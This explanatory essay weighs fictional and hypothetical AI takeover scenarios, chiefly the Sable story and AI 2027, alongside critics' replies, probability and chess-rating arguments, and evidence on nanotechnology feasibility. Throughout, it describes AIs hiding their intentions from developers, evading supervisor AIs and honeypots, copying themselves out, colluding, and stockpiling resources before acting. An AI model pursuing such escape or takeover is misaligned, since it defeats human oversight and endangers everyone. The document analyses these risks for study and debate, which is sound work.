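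Real events don't have to seem plausible to readers. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that readers would have accepted a plot in which Galvanic's chatbot identifies as Adolf Hitler while the company wins a US defence contract, but they note that much the same happened with xAI and its chatbot Grok. They also imagine describing the present to someone in 1925, who would need a new worldview as well as an explanation of the technology. They expect the real future to be full of such oddities, but they left them out of their story, which they call "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

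Retelling can take this further. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what changed when a video channel fitted the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes. The producers cut or simplified several plot points. They also made Sable more like current AI systems, because the book had given it several abilities that no leading model yet had.

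This shows that Yudkowsky and Soares described a weaker machine than the one they believe is possible, but it isn't evidence that their belief is right. If rapid self-improvement turns out to be impossible, the slow version was the accurate one.

### Opponents who fail when the plot needs them to

An author decides both what the machine tries and whether it works, and several reviewers think this made things too easy for Sable. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that nothing guarantees Sable's successes and that people could have stopped it at each obstacle. Researchers might have become alarmed when it began to think in a language they couldn't read, and better security might have kept it from stealing a copy of itself.

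Kraus also objects that the rest of the world barely changes. By the end of its training, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus described in December 2025 as arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Yet there are no meaningful AI regulations, and hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks and blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

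By September 2026, Axios and Scripps News were explaining to general readers how AI might kill them, so if a mysterious plague broke out, somebody would surely suspect an AI. It is much less certain that the suspicion would lead to effective action.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, observed that people reasoning about advanced AI usually imagine it arriving in a world basically like the present, although almost everyone agrees that the world will be different by then. The Sable story shares this fault, partly because it starts soon, which was easier to write. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later, and its short answer is "We can hope so."

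In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they placed the company at the more paranoid end of the realistic range so that readers would not think Sable's success depended on a cynical view of AI companies. Galvanic uses other AIs as supervisors and sets honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that real companies are less careful, and argue that only the most reckless one matters, because if three responsible companies hold back, a fourth can still build the machine.

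This is hard to reconcile with Kraus's complaint that Galvanic does no real safety testing, since a honeypot is a kind of safety test. Buck Shlegeris (2025), a safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, takes a position between the two in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thinks they tried to portray a very responsible company but left out precautions he would take with a team of ten. He doesn't think this damages the argument much, because a reader can take Galvanic for a real company that is not impressively responsible.

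Another dispute concerns how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) argues that the story depends on a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, which the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't need one. Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) adds that the story deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost power. Collier answered in the comments on Harms's piece that Sable nevertheless "wakes up overnight" with a new ability and a new desire to escape.

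Harms and Collier discuss different leaps. Harms is right that Sable improves slowly after its escape, but this doesn't explain the leap that produced Sable. Shlegeris finds that leap somewhat implausible too. In the story, the company discovers how to run the AI's thinking in parallel and immediately does so on a massive scale. Engineers would probably increase the scale in steps, if only for practical reasons. He adds that a gradual increase would probably still have ended badly if the company was as incautious as he expects.

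Collier also objects to the assumption that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. The supplement's short answer for why Sable has no equals is "In part because it's realistic." But the book mentions an alternative plot in which thousands of superhuman AIs wait for the right moment to act, and according to a supplement passage that Harms quotes, the number of such AIs is hard to settle. Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The dispute about rivals therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and a story can't settle that question.

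In *AI 2027*, other American companies trail the leader by three to nine months, and by September 2027 a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Their presence doesn't save anyone. In Harms's reading, these rivals matter mainly because the race makes it harder to slow down, and the characters who want to keep using Agent-4 do cite the Chinese competitor.

Sable may be weaker than a real superintelligence, and its opponents may be more helpful than real ones would be. We can't simply offset one kind of error against the other, because there is no common scale for measuring them.

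### Twelve steps at 80 per cent

An author who judged the machine and its opponents perfectly would still have a problem with detail. Suppose that a plan has twelve steps and that each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8^12 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. The calculation about forty chess moves concerned an author guessing what a better player would choose. This one applies even if the AI follows the author's plan exactly.

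The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 95% per step the plan works 54% of the time, and at 60% it works about once in 460 attempts. The number of steps is also partly a matter of style. Kraus sums up the Sable story in nine, but a novelist could divide the same events into fifty without making them any less likely. A critic who counts fifty steps should therefore assign each step a higher probability than a critic who counts nine.

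A script also allows only one attempt at each step, whereas an AI might try again. With a second, independent attempt at every step, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole plan 61% of the time. In practice, a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and make the second less likely to succeed.

Having several routes helps too. If there are ten separate plans, each with a 7% chance, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one would work is

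1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.51.

With a hundred such plans it is above 99.9%. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point without numbers when they write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that ten or a hundred stories might convince readers better than one.

However, the routes are probably not independent, because they are likely to share steps. In most of them, the AI has to hide its intentions from its makers and obtain unmonitored computers. If all ten plans begin with the same six steps and differ only in the last six, the chance that at least one works falls from 51% to about 25%. Adding more plans hardly helps, because the shared half succeeds only 26% of the time. The plans may also all fail for a reason that none of them includes, such as a government more alert than any of the authors assumed. Ten stories by the same two people are especially likely to share mistakes.

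The same arithmetic applies to any detailed forecast, whether or not it involves a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the details of their story to the exact weather a month from now. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed account of how everything goes, and an optimist's account with twelve steps, each 80% likely, would also have a 7% chance of coming true. So would a similar twelve-step forecast of an ordinary bakery's coming year, even if its author could safely bet that the bakery would still be selling bread at the end of the year.

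## Knowing who will win without knowing how

People often make bets like the one on the bakery. A visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport can't predict any of the turns, but she trusted the outcome enough to buy a plane ticket. According to Read the Sequences, she needs to know only that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there, and knows the city. She doesn't need to know the city herself, or even where the drive starts.

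A commenter on the same essay on the discussion forum LessWrong sees no mystery in this, and gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will predictably stay at about 20°C because the thermostat responds to whatever happens. Similarly, a driver who meets a closed road takes another one. Such predictions may seem odd because people usually imagine the future by working forward from the present one step at a time.

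Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being unsure what a more intelligent agent will do while being confident of the outcome its actions will lead to. The name honours Vinge, but the idea is hard to reconcile with his view that the world after the singularity is intrinsically unknowable. If Vingean uncertainty is justified, people can know at least one important thing about a mind greater than their own, which is whether it will get what it wants.

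### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital explains the idea with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, Anna, the club player, writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to play each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using her probabilities, so if she gives a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

In any position, then, Anna has the same expectations about either opponent's next move. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue relies only on her chess knowledge and plays worse than she does, because she always plays the best move she can see and RandomBlue plays it only some of the time.

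In the extreme case, Anna knows only the rules and gives each of twenty legal moves a 5% probability. Her probabilities are well calibrated, because exactly one of the twenty will happen. RandomBlue now moves completely at random, but Anna still expects Deep Blue to win.

Her beliefs about the moves need not settle her belief about the result, even though a chess game consists only of moves.

1. In every position, Anna gives the same probabilities to Deep Blue's next move and to RandomBlue's.
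2. By multiplying these together, along with the probabilities of her own replies, she can get the probability of any complete game.
3. The moves of a complete game show who won it.
4. So if she adds up the probabilities of all the games that she loses, she will get the same total for both opponents.

The steps are valid, but Anna cannot do the addition because there are too many possible games. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 31, so a game of forty moves a side could go in roughly 10^119 ways. Anna believes Deep Blue will win because of its record. In Arbital's terms, her beliefs about the consequences of Deep Blue's actions are not fully contained in her beliefs about the actions.

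Arbital attributes this to her lack of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person would know everything that follows from what she already knows. Anna knows the rules of chess, which determine the winning moves, but she doesn't know what those moves are. If she were logically omniscient, she would see at once that her move probabilities imply a loss for Deep Blue. Since Deep Blue's record implies that it would win, she would shift probability towards the strong moves until her probabilities agreed with the record. RandomBlue would then win as often as Deep Blue.

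Anna's probabilities describe how likely each move is, but they leave out the fact that Deep Blue picks a move because it is sound. A simplified game shows the difference this makes. On each of ten turns, the machine must choose between a sound move and a mistake that loses the game much later. Deep Blue can tell them apart and chooses the sound move every time. Anna can't, so she gives each move 50%. RandomBlue is therefore in effect tossing a coin, and its chance of choosing the sound move on all ten turns is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Even if Anna could put 90% on the sound move every time, RandomBlue would avoid a mistake in only 35% of games.

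For the same reason, a surprising move means opposite things from the two opponents. Suppose Anna gave a queen sacrifice a 2% chance, and it happens. If RandomBlue played it, the random draw was probably a blunder, and she expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue played it, Deep Blue must have rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the moves she thought were best. She concludes that it found something she missed, and expects to do worse than before. She can infer this only because she already knows who her opponent is, since a stranger's queen sacrifice could be either brilliant or a blunder.

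### Ratings predict results without predicting moves

Chess players have a standard way of putting numbers on such expectations. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. The expected score is then 10/11, or about 0.91. With an 800-point advantage the odds are a hundred to one, and the expected score is about 0.99.

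The formula doesn't refer to moves, positions or even chess. It also doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching a score. A player who scores 91 points in 100 games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82 and drawn 18.

Real games fit the formula well even when the players are very unequal. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports 53 games in which one player's rating was exactly 700 points higher. The favourites scored 98.1%, and the formula gives 98.3%. When a player wins every game, we can tell from the results that they are better, but not how much better. The rules of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, treat the rating difference implied by a perfect score as indeterminate and enter it as a notional 800 points.

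Ye and his colleagues built something close to a real RandomBlue. They trained a small neural network to copy the moves Stockfish chose in positions from 100,000 online games. In new positions, the network chose Stockfish's move about 37% of the time. In a tournament among several programs, it was rated 1467 and Stockfish 2689. According to the formula, it would score less than one point in a thousand games against Stockfish. The network plays the move with the highest predicted probability, which should make it stronger than a true RandomBlue, which picks moves at random and sometimes plays an unlikely one.

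Better copying does lead to better play, as Vinge's Principle would suggest. Another of their programs matched Stockfish's move 49% of the time and earned a rating of 1995. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used ten million games to train much larger networks to predict how highly Stockfish would rate each legal move. Their best network reached 2299 in a tournament where Stockfish reached 2711, so by the formula it would score between eight and nine points in a hundred games against Stockfish. They could not close the remaining gap by making the networks larger.

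Their results also show that a rating predicts performance only against the kind of opponent it was earned against. On the website Lichess, the same network earned 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Taken at face value, those ratings imply that the network would score 97% against itself. This limit is a problem for anyone who wants to extend our confidence in chess predictions to a different contest.

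### Four conditions

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish. They argue that nobody knows which moves Stockfish will play, but everybody can be sure it will beat any human, and they think people can be equally sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. This inference from skill to victory needs at least four things.

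- **A known goal.** Anna would be wrong to bet on Deep Blue if its operators had set it to lose politely to a visiting child.
- **Known superiority in this contest.** Kasparov's chess rating is no reason to back him in a boxing match.
- **Room above human skill.** Noughts and crosses has none.
- **A starting position that is not already lost.** Deep Blue with a bare king would lose to a club player with a full set of pieces.

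Chess meets all four conditions. Its rules define winning and give both sides the same pieces. The record of games shows who is better, and it also shows that skill can exceed the human level, since computers now beat every human. In a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, someone has to argue for each condition separately.

The goal is the least certain of the four, because engineers do not write goals into a modern AI the way Deep Blue's programmers told it what a win was. But predicting some of an AI's behavior may not require knowing its ultimate goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. People who found it could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. Similarly, someone might predict that an AI would gather money and computing power without knowing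 what it would use them for or whether its plans would harm people.

No superintelligence has ever competed with humanity, so there is no record from which to judge its superiority. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the argument usually offered instead, that greater intelligence would give AI systems better access to power and resources than people have. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to history, comparing humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. That is evidence about technology, and only indirectly about intelligence, since the Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs. Many thousands of local allies and smallpox also helped the Spaniards win. The comparison makes it plausible that a side with unfamiliar weapons would win, but it is much weaker evidence than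 the thousands of games behind a chess rating.

The starting position may favour humanity. People own the data centres and the power stations, and an AI has no body. In the comments on Heninger's post *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader observes that in Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who began with enough extra stones. Another replies that people are busy giving AIs as many stones as they can. This is a good reply, because the starting position depends on when the contest begins. The longer an AI waited, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, the more stones it would collect.

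### Pinball and the limits of prediction

There is an objection from chaos theory to the remaining condition, room above human skill. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that its later behaviour becomes unpredictable. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses pinball to argue that chaos limits every mind, however intelligent.

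He considers a ball bouncing between three discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the discs are at least L = 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d.

1. The ball strikes the curved edge of a disc at an angle that is off by at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this error, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, its path is off by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

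The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it begins at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after twelve bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Better equipment gains very little, since it takes aim five times as precise to predict one more bounce, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better than the width of an atom.

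AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this to argue against one kind of takeover story. In the story, an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this sets off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point it would run through something chaotic. The paper also argues that if parts of the brain are chaotic, an AI could not find the perfect thing to say by testing phrases on an exact simulation of the listener, because the simulation would soon stop matching the real person.

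This is a good objection to plans fixed entirely in advance, but thermostats and drivers adjust as they go. Heninger's limit of twelve bounces applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. He acknowledges that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. Commenters on his post argue that he has mistaken a limit on prediction for a limit on control. One quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them. Another points out that engineers contain the highly chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor with control systems that are fast but not especially clever.

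Control requires the ability to keep intervening. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, notes that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system can no longer steer it, and that opponents could make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers. An AI that could act only rarely, or could not see the effects of its actions, would be much more like someone who launches a pinball and walks away.

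Even where control is impossible, chaos limits people as well as machines. A superintelligence's advantage depends on what AI Impacts calls headroom, the gap between human ability and the best ability possible. A low ceiling reduces the headroom, but people may still be far below it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the chaos objection proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan successfully either. Defending the objection would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities that help with planning, while leaving room for the progress that almost everyone expects from human science.

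Weather forecasting shows how easily people misjudge such a limit. Heninger and Johnson wrote that detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and the conventional limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that researchers made skilful predictions of past weather at least 33 days ahead by using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions. They showed that suitable starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them before the weather happens. The improvement was also smaller when they tried the adjusted conditions in a second weather model. Chaos still limits prediction, but the limit seems to be further away than most people thought.

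None of this shows that the skills a takeover would need can be improved far beyond human level. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for guessing that a superintelligence could crack the secrets of DNA in less than a week. It points out that their own early chapters describe how badly people predict one kind of complex system, AI models. Living cells might be similarly hard to predict, and a superintelligence might need years of experiments to understand them. AI Impacts expects chaos to make the difference in skill smaller than people might assume, but thinks it unlikely that humans with specialised AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

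### When the path is easier to predict than the outcome

In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that in many cases the outcome is "more predictable than the pathway", since different routes can end in the same place. Their book calls the predictable things "easy calls" and the unpredictable ones "hard calls". Its example, in a passage that Quirk quotes, is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will certainly melt.

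The ice cube and Stockfish are predictable for different reasons. Almost every way the molecules could move ends with melted ice, so the outcome doesn't depend on anything steering them. Few ways of playing chess beat a grandmaster, and Stockfish wins because it picks those few. RandomBlue shows how to tell the two cases apart, by replacing the actions with random ones and checking whether the outcome stays the same. The ice still melts, but the chess program loses. A takeover is like the chess game, because an AI that acted at random would not take over anything. The prediction of a takeover therefore has to rest on the four conditions, because physics doesn't make a takeover certain the way it makes melting certain.

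Yudkowsky and Soares's book also includes an easy call that turned out wrong. In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. According to Quirk, they mention her as a ray of hope. Her survival doesn't show that the prediction was unreasonable, because one-in-a-million events sometimes happen.

A match between two equally strong grandmasters is a better test, because the claim fails there. Both players want to win, both are highly skilled, stronger play is possible, and neither starts from a lost position. But the expected score is 0.5, so knowing how good they are doesn't help predict the winner. The first few moves are easier to predict than the result, because players tend to choose popular openings. When Ruoss and his colleagues tested their networks on positions from new games, 14.7% had already occurred in the training games,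 most of them from very early in the game. The outcome is more predictable than the path only if one side is clearly stronger.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that humanity's contest with an AI could be nearly even because people, unlike a human playing chess alone, would have AI tools of their own. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one run by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI company to have no great advantage, because they think chaos makes superior intelligence less useful for strategies that take years than for tasks like engineering. As evidence they cite Swedish army tests, on which future doctors scored higher on average (7.4) than future members of parliament (6.4) or future heads of large companies (6.7).

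The Swedish figures are weak support. AI Impacts points out that they would look the same if leaders also needed charisma and selectors had to trade some intelligence for it. Everyone tested was human, so the scores show little about a mind far outside the human range. The comparison between the two companies assumes that the human side's AI tools stay loyal, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

But Barak and Edelman's argument can weaken the prediction even if people with AI tools don't fully match a superintelligence. In chess, a 100-point rating advantage gives an expected score of only 0.64. If a superintelligence had a similar advantage over people using AI tools, it would be more likely than not to win, which is alarming, but we couldn't predict its victory with confidence.

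## When a human plan sets a lower bound

Forecasting who would win requires comparing the two sides' skill, and nobody can measure a superintelligence's skill. A plan that works would make the comparison unnecessary. If a person can describe a way for an AI to take control, a superintelligence could use that plan or a better one. On this reading, the story sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A storyteller can then say, without contradiction, that the plan matters and that a real superintelligence would not follow it.

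People often reason this way. If a timetable lists a bus that reaches the airport in fifty minutes, a resourceful traveller's friends can conclude that she can get there in fifty minutes or less, without guessing whether she will get a lift or find a faster train. This assumes that the bus is running and that she can find the stop and pay the fare, and it doesn't show that she wants to go to the airport.

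### The argument step by step

A human-findable plan is one that some person could think of and write down in advance. Let H be the set of human-findable plans for taking control of the world, and let A be the set of plans that a particular AI could find and carry out. For any plan x, let p(x) be the chance that x would succeed if that AI tried it.

1. Every plan in H is also in A.
2. So the best plan in A has at least as high a chance of success as the best plan in H. In symbols, max p(x) over A ≥ max p(x) over H.
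3. The AI chooses well, meaning that it picks the plan in A with the highest chance of success.
4. So if the AI tries to take control, its chance of success is at least that of the best human-findable plan.

Step 2 is true for the same reason that the tallest person in France is at least as tall as the tallest person in Paris. It holds however strange the extra plans in A are, and even if no human could predict them, so the argument is compatible with Vinge's Principle.

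Step 1 is stronger than a storyteller needs, and taken literally it is false. A general who plots a coup may rely on officers who have served under him for twenty years, and intelligence alone would not give an AI that history with them. But the argument also works for a single plan. If the AI could find and carry out the story's plan, s, then its best plan has at least a probability p(s) of success.

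Step 3 requires good judgement as well as many options. Suppose the story's plan has a 30% chance of success and the AI knows this. It also thinks of a hundred wilder plans, each with a 5% chance, but its estimates for these are rough and it happens to rate one at 50%. If it trusts that estimate, it will choose the wilder plan and cut its chance from 30% to 5%. A superintelligence should be much better than people at avoiding this mistake, since it is good at strategy. An AI that was inventive but judged its own ideas poorly might do worse than the story's plan.

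### Uneven abilities and missing resources

A superintelligence should find a published plan easily, because AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may well include the story. But the people responsible for security can read the story too, so a fair estimate of p(s) has to assume they know the plan.

Carrying the plan out is harder, particularly for an AI with uneven abilities. MIRI expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and only strong ones to fall well outside the human range. A plan usually needs all of its steps, so one weakness can matter more than many strengths. Suppose a plan has twelve steps, and an AI has a 99% chance of success at eleven of them but only a 5% chance at the other, which involves keeping up a false identity for a year. Its chance of completing the plan is

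0.99^11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5%. An AI with an 80% chance at every step would have a 7% chance overall, although it is worse at eleven of the twelve.

An AI with uneven abilities might pay someone to do what it can't, or choose a plan that avoids the difficult step, but it would have to know about its weakness to do either. Its chances of success would then depend on the substitute plan, so the human-written story would no longer set a lower bound on them. The lower-bound argument is therefore most reliable for very strong AIs and least reliable for the first ones that might attempt a takeover.

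A story's plan also sets a lower bound only for AIs with at least as much computing power, access and time as the fictional AI has. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* runs as a huge number of fast copies inside a company that relies on it. The same AI on one rented computer could not follow the same plan, and neither could a much smarter AI whose operators checked everything it did.

### What the bound leaves open

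The argument sets a lower bound on an AI's chance of success if it tries to take control, but doesn't address whether it would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sorts the prerequisites for a rational takeover attempt into three categories, one of which concerns the kind of system the AI is. For example, the AI has to act on the plans it makes, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. If a story shows that an AI would have at least a 30% chance of success if it tried, and there is a 10% chance that it would try, then the chance of a takeover is at least 3%. If the AI would never try, the chance is zero, however good the story's plan is.

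A sceptic can be right that the story is very improbable even if it sets a lower bound. The more good alternatives an AI has, the better its prospects are and the less likely it is to use the story's plan.

The lower-bound argument also doesn't show how fast events would go. If the story's plan takes two years and has a 30% chance of success, the AI could take control within two years with at least that chance. But an AI in no hurry might prefer a plan that takes twenty years and has a 90% chance. People who read the story as a lower bound sometimes assume that the AI's actual plan would be faster as well as more likely to succeed, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to be faster.

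### The plan that looks best

The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of p(s), and the way authors choose plans tends to inflate that estimate. An author who wants a convincing story will consider several plans and keep the one that seems most likely to work, which is probably one whose chances she has overestimated. Companies that bid for oil fields have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the company whose geologists were too optimistic.

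Suppose that an author thinks of twenty plans and that each really has a 10% chance of success. Her estimates are right on average, but they contain random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of twenty estimates will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations too high:

10 + 1.87 × 10 ≈ 29.

So the author will write a story about a plan that seems to have a 29% chance of working but really has a 10% chance. Considering more plans makes the exaggeration worse. If she considers a hundred, the best-looking one will seem to have a 35% chance.

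Some plans are better than others, so the search has some value. If the plans' true chances of success vary around 10% with a standard deviation of five points, the best-looking of twenty will seem to have a 31% chance, but its true chance will be about 14% on average.

An overestimate can make a lower bound false. If the author gives her plan a 29% chance of success and its true chance is 10%, a superintelligence whose best plan has a 20% chance would do worse than her supposed minimum. One remedy is to ask someone who didn't help choose the plan to estimate its chance of success. That person will make errors too, but selecting the plan won't have biased that estimate upwards.

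The bias is smaller when authors choose plans for reasons other than how likely they seem to work. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's route partly because readers could follow it, and some authors may keep their most dangerous ideas to themselves. The correction for this bias should be larger when an author picks a plan because it looks unstoppable.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) contains the best-known plan that its author explicitly calls a lower bound. A superintelligence builds self-replicating machines about the size of bacteria and uses them to kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky says he usually picks nanotechnology because researchers have already analysed in some detail what such machines could do at a minimum. The machines would also free the AI from human infrastructure. If it killed everyone while it still depended on power stations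 run by people, it would soon lose power and shut down.

The analysis Yudkowsky has in mind gives a lower bound on what molecular machines could do once built. His conclusion is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do starting from today's laboratories, so it also requires a way to build the first machine.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines how close anyone had come to building such machines. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase, and the earliest use titotal could find was a tweet from September 2021. The closest real science is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, building diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to place reactive molecules precisely.

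The main attempt at this was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s under Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They hoped to assemble many complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the project's listed publications were theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool that was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. When the tool pulled back, it tended to tear the carbon off again. With germanium in its tip, it failed four times out of five, and with silicon, it failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools could fuse on contact and become useless.

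Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months working on diamond, his team had only a few poor images of its surface, so they switched to silicon, which is much easier to handle. In 2023 he said that nobody had yet used a scanning probe, the standard instrument for moving single atoms, to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. In the post, titotal concluded that the research was "fairly dead" but might revive, and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories of this kind were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is similarly "highly uncertain" in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* about whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's resources.

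A superintelligence would not be limited to the current rate of research, but titotal expects experiments to slow it down however well it thinks. If it relied on human laboratories, it would have to work at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build one first, which would take time and give them a chance to notice.

Yudkowsky had already responded to an objection of this type in *AGI ruin*. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into, but ask less often now that the AI system AlphaFold 2 is good at it. AlphaFold 2 is nowhere near superintelligent, so its success is a good reason to distrust confident claims that no AI could solve a particular scientific problem. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from a large archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. No comparable archive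 exists for diamondoid mechanosynthesis, so an AI might have to do many of the experiments itself.

In November 2023 Yudkowsky commented on titotal's post that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. In reply, titotal pointed out that covalent bonds are the most common bonds in organic chemistry and that every living bacterium is full of them. So the new phrase doesn't identify any particular technology. It avoids the objection about diamond but gives a physicist much less to check.

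### What experimenters have done since 2023

The research did revive. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, tall molecules stand on the surface and the flat silicon end of the probe moves over them. Each molecule can image the silicon and can also serve as a tool.

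In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that hold a pair of carbon atoms on a small diamond-like cage containing a germanium atom. They lined up a molecule with a prepared spot on a silicon surface, brought the two together until the carbon bonded to the silicon, and then pulled them apart. In 184 of 197 attempts (93%), the bond to the germanium broke and the carbon stayed in the intended position. They arranged nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X.

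They also added carbon pairs to pairs already in place, which produced chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the structure without a mistake.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the details. The team used the same kind of tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating that Cowie and her colleagues had used to prepare the site. The tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and in other cases pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the team could manage only about five steps in a row when they wanted a specific arrangement. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all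 163 attempts.

"Fairly dead" was a reasonable description in 2023 but is now out of date. Experimenters can place a pair of carbon atoms where they want it, which the earlier project never managed in a laboratory. But they do it on silicon instead of diamond, in a vacuum, at four degrees above absolute zero, and one pair at a time. With a 93% success rate, the chance of a hundred transfers in a row without a mistake is about one in 1,400, and a bacterium contains many billions of atoms. Better tools and error correction would help. Blue and colleagues have a preliminary form of error correction, in which the tool picks up stray silicon atoms. Nobody has yet used the method to build a working machine, let alone one that copies itself.

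The history is also a reason to distrust anyone's timetable. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Titotal pronounced the research fairly dead, but it produced results again within about two years.

### "It would find another way"

If a plan cannot work, p(s) is zero, and the lower-bound argument shows only that the AI's best plan has at least a zero chance of success, which is true of any machine. A critic who proves that a plan is infeasible removes that plan as a reason to think superintelligence is strong, but doesn't show that superintelligence is weak.

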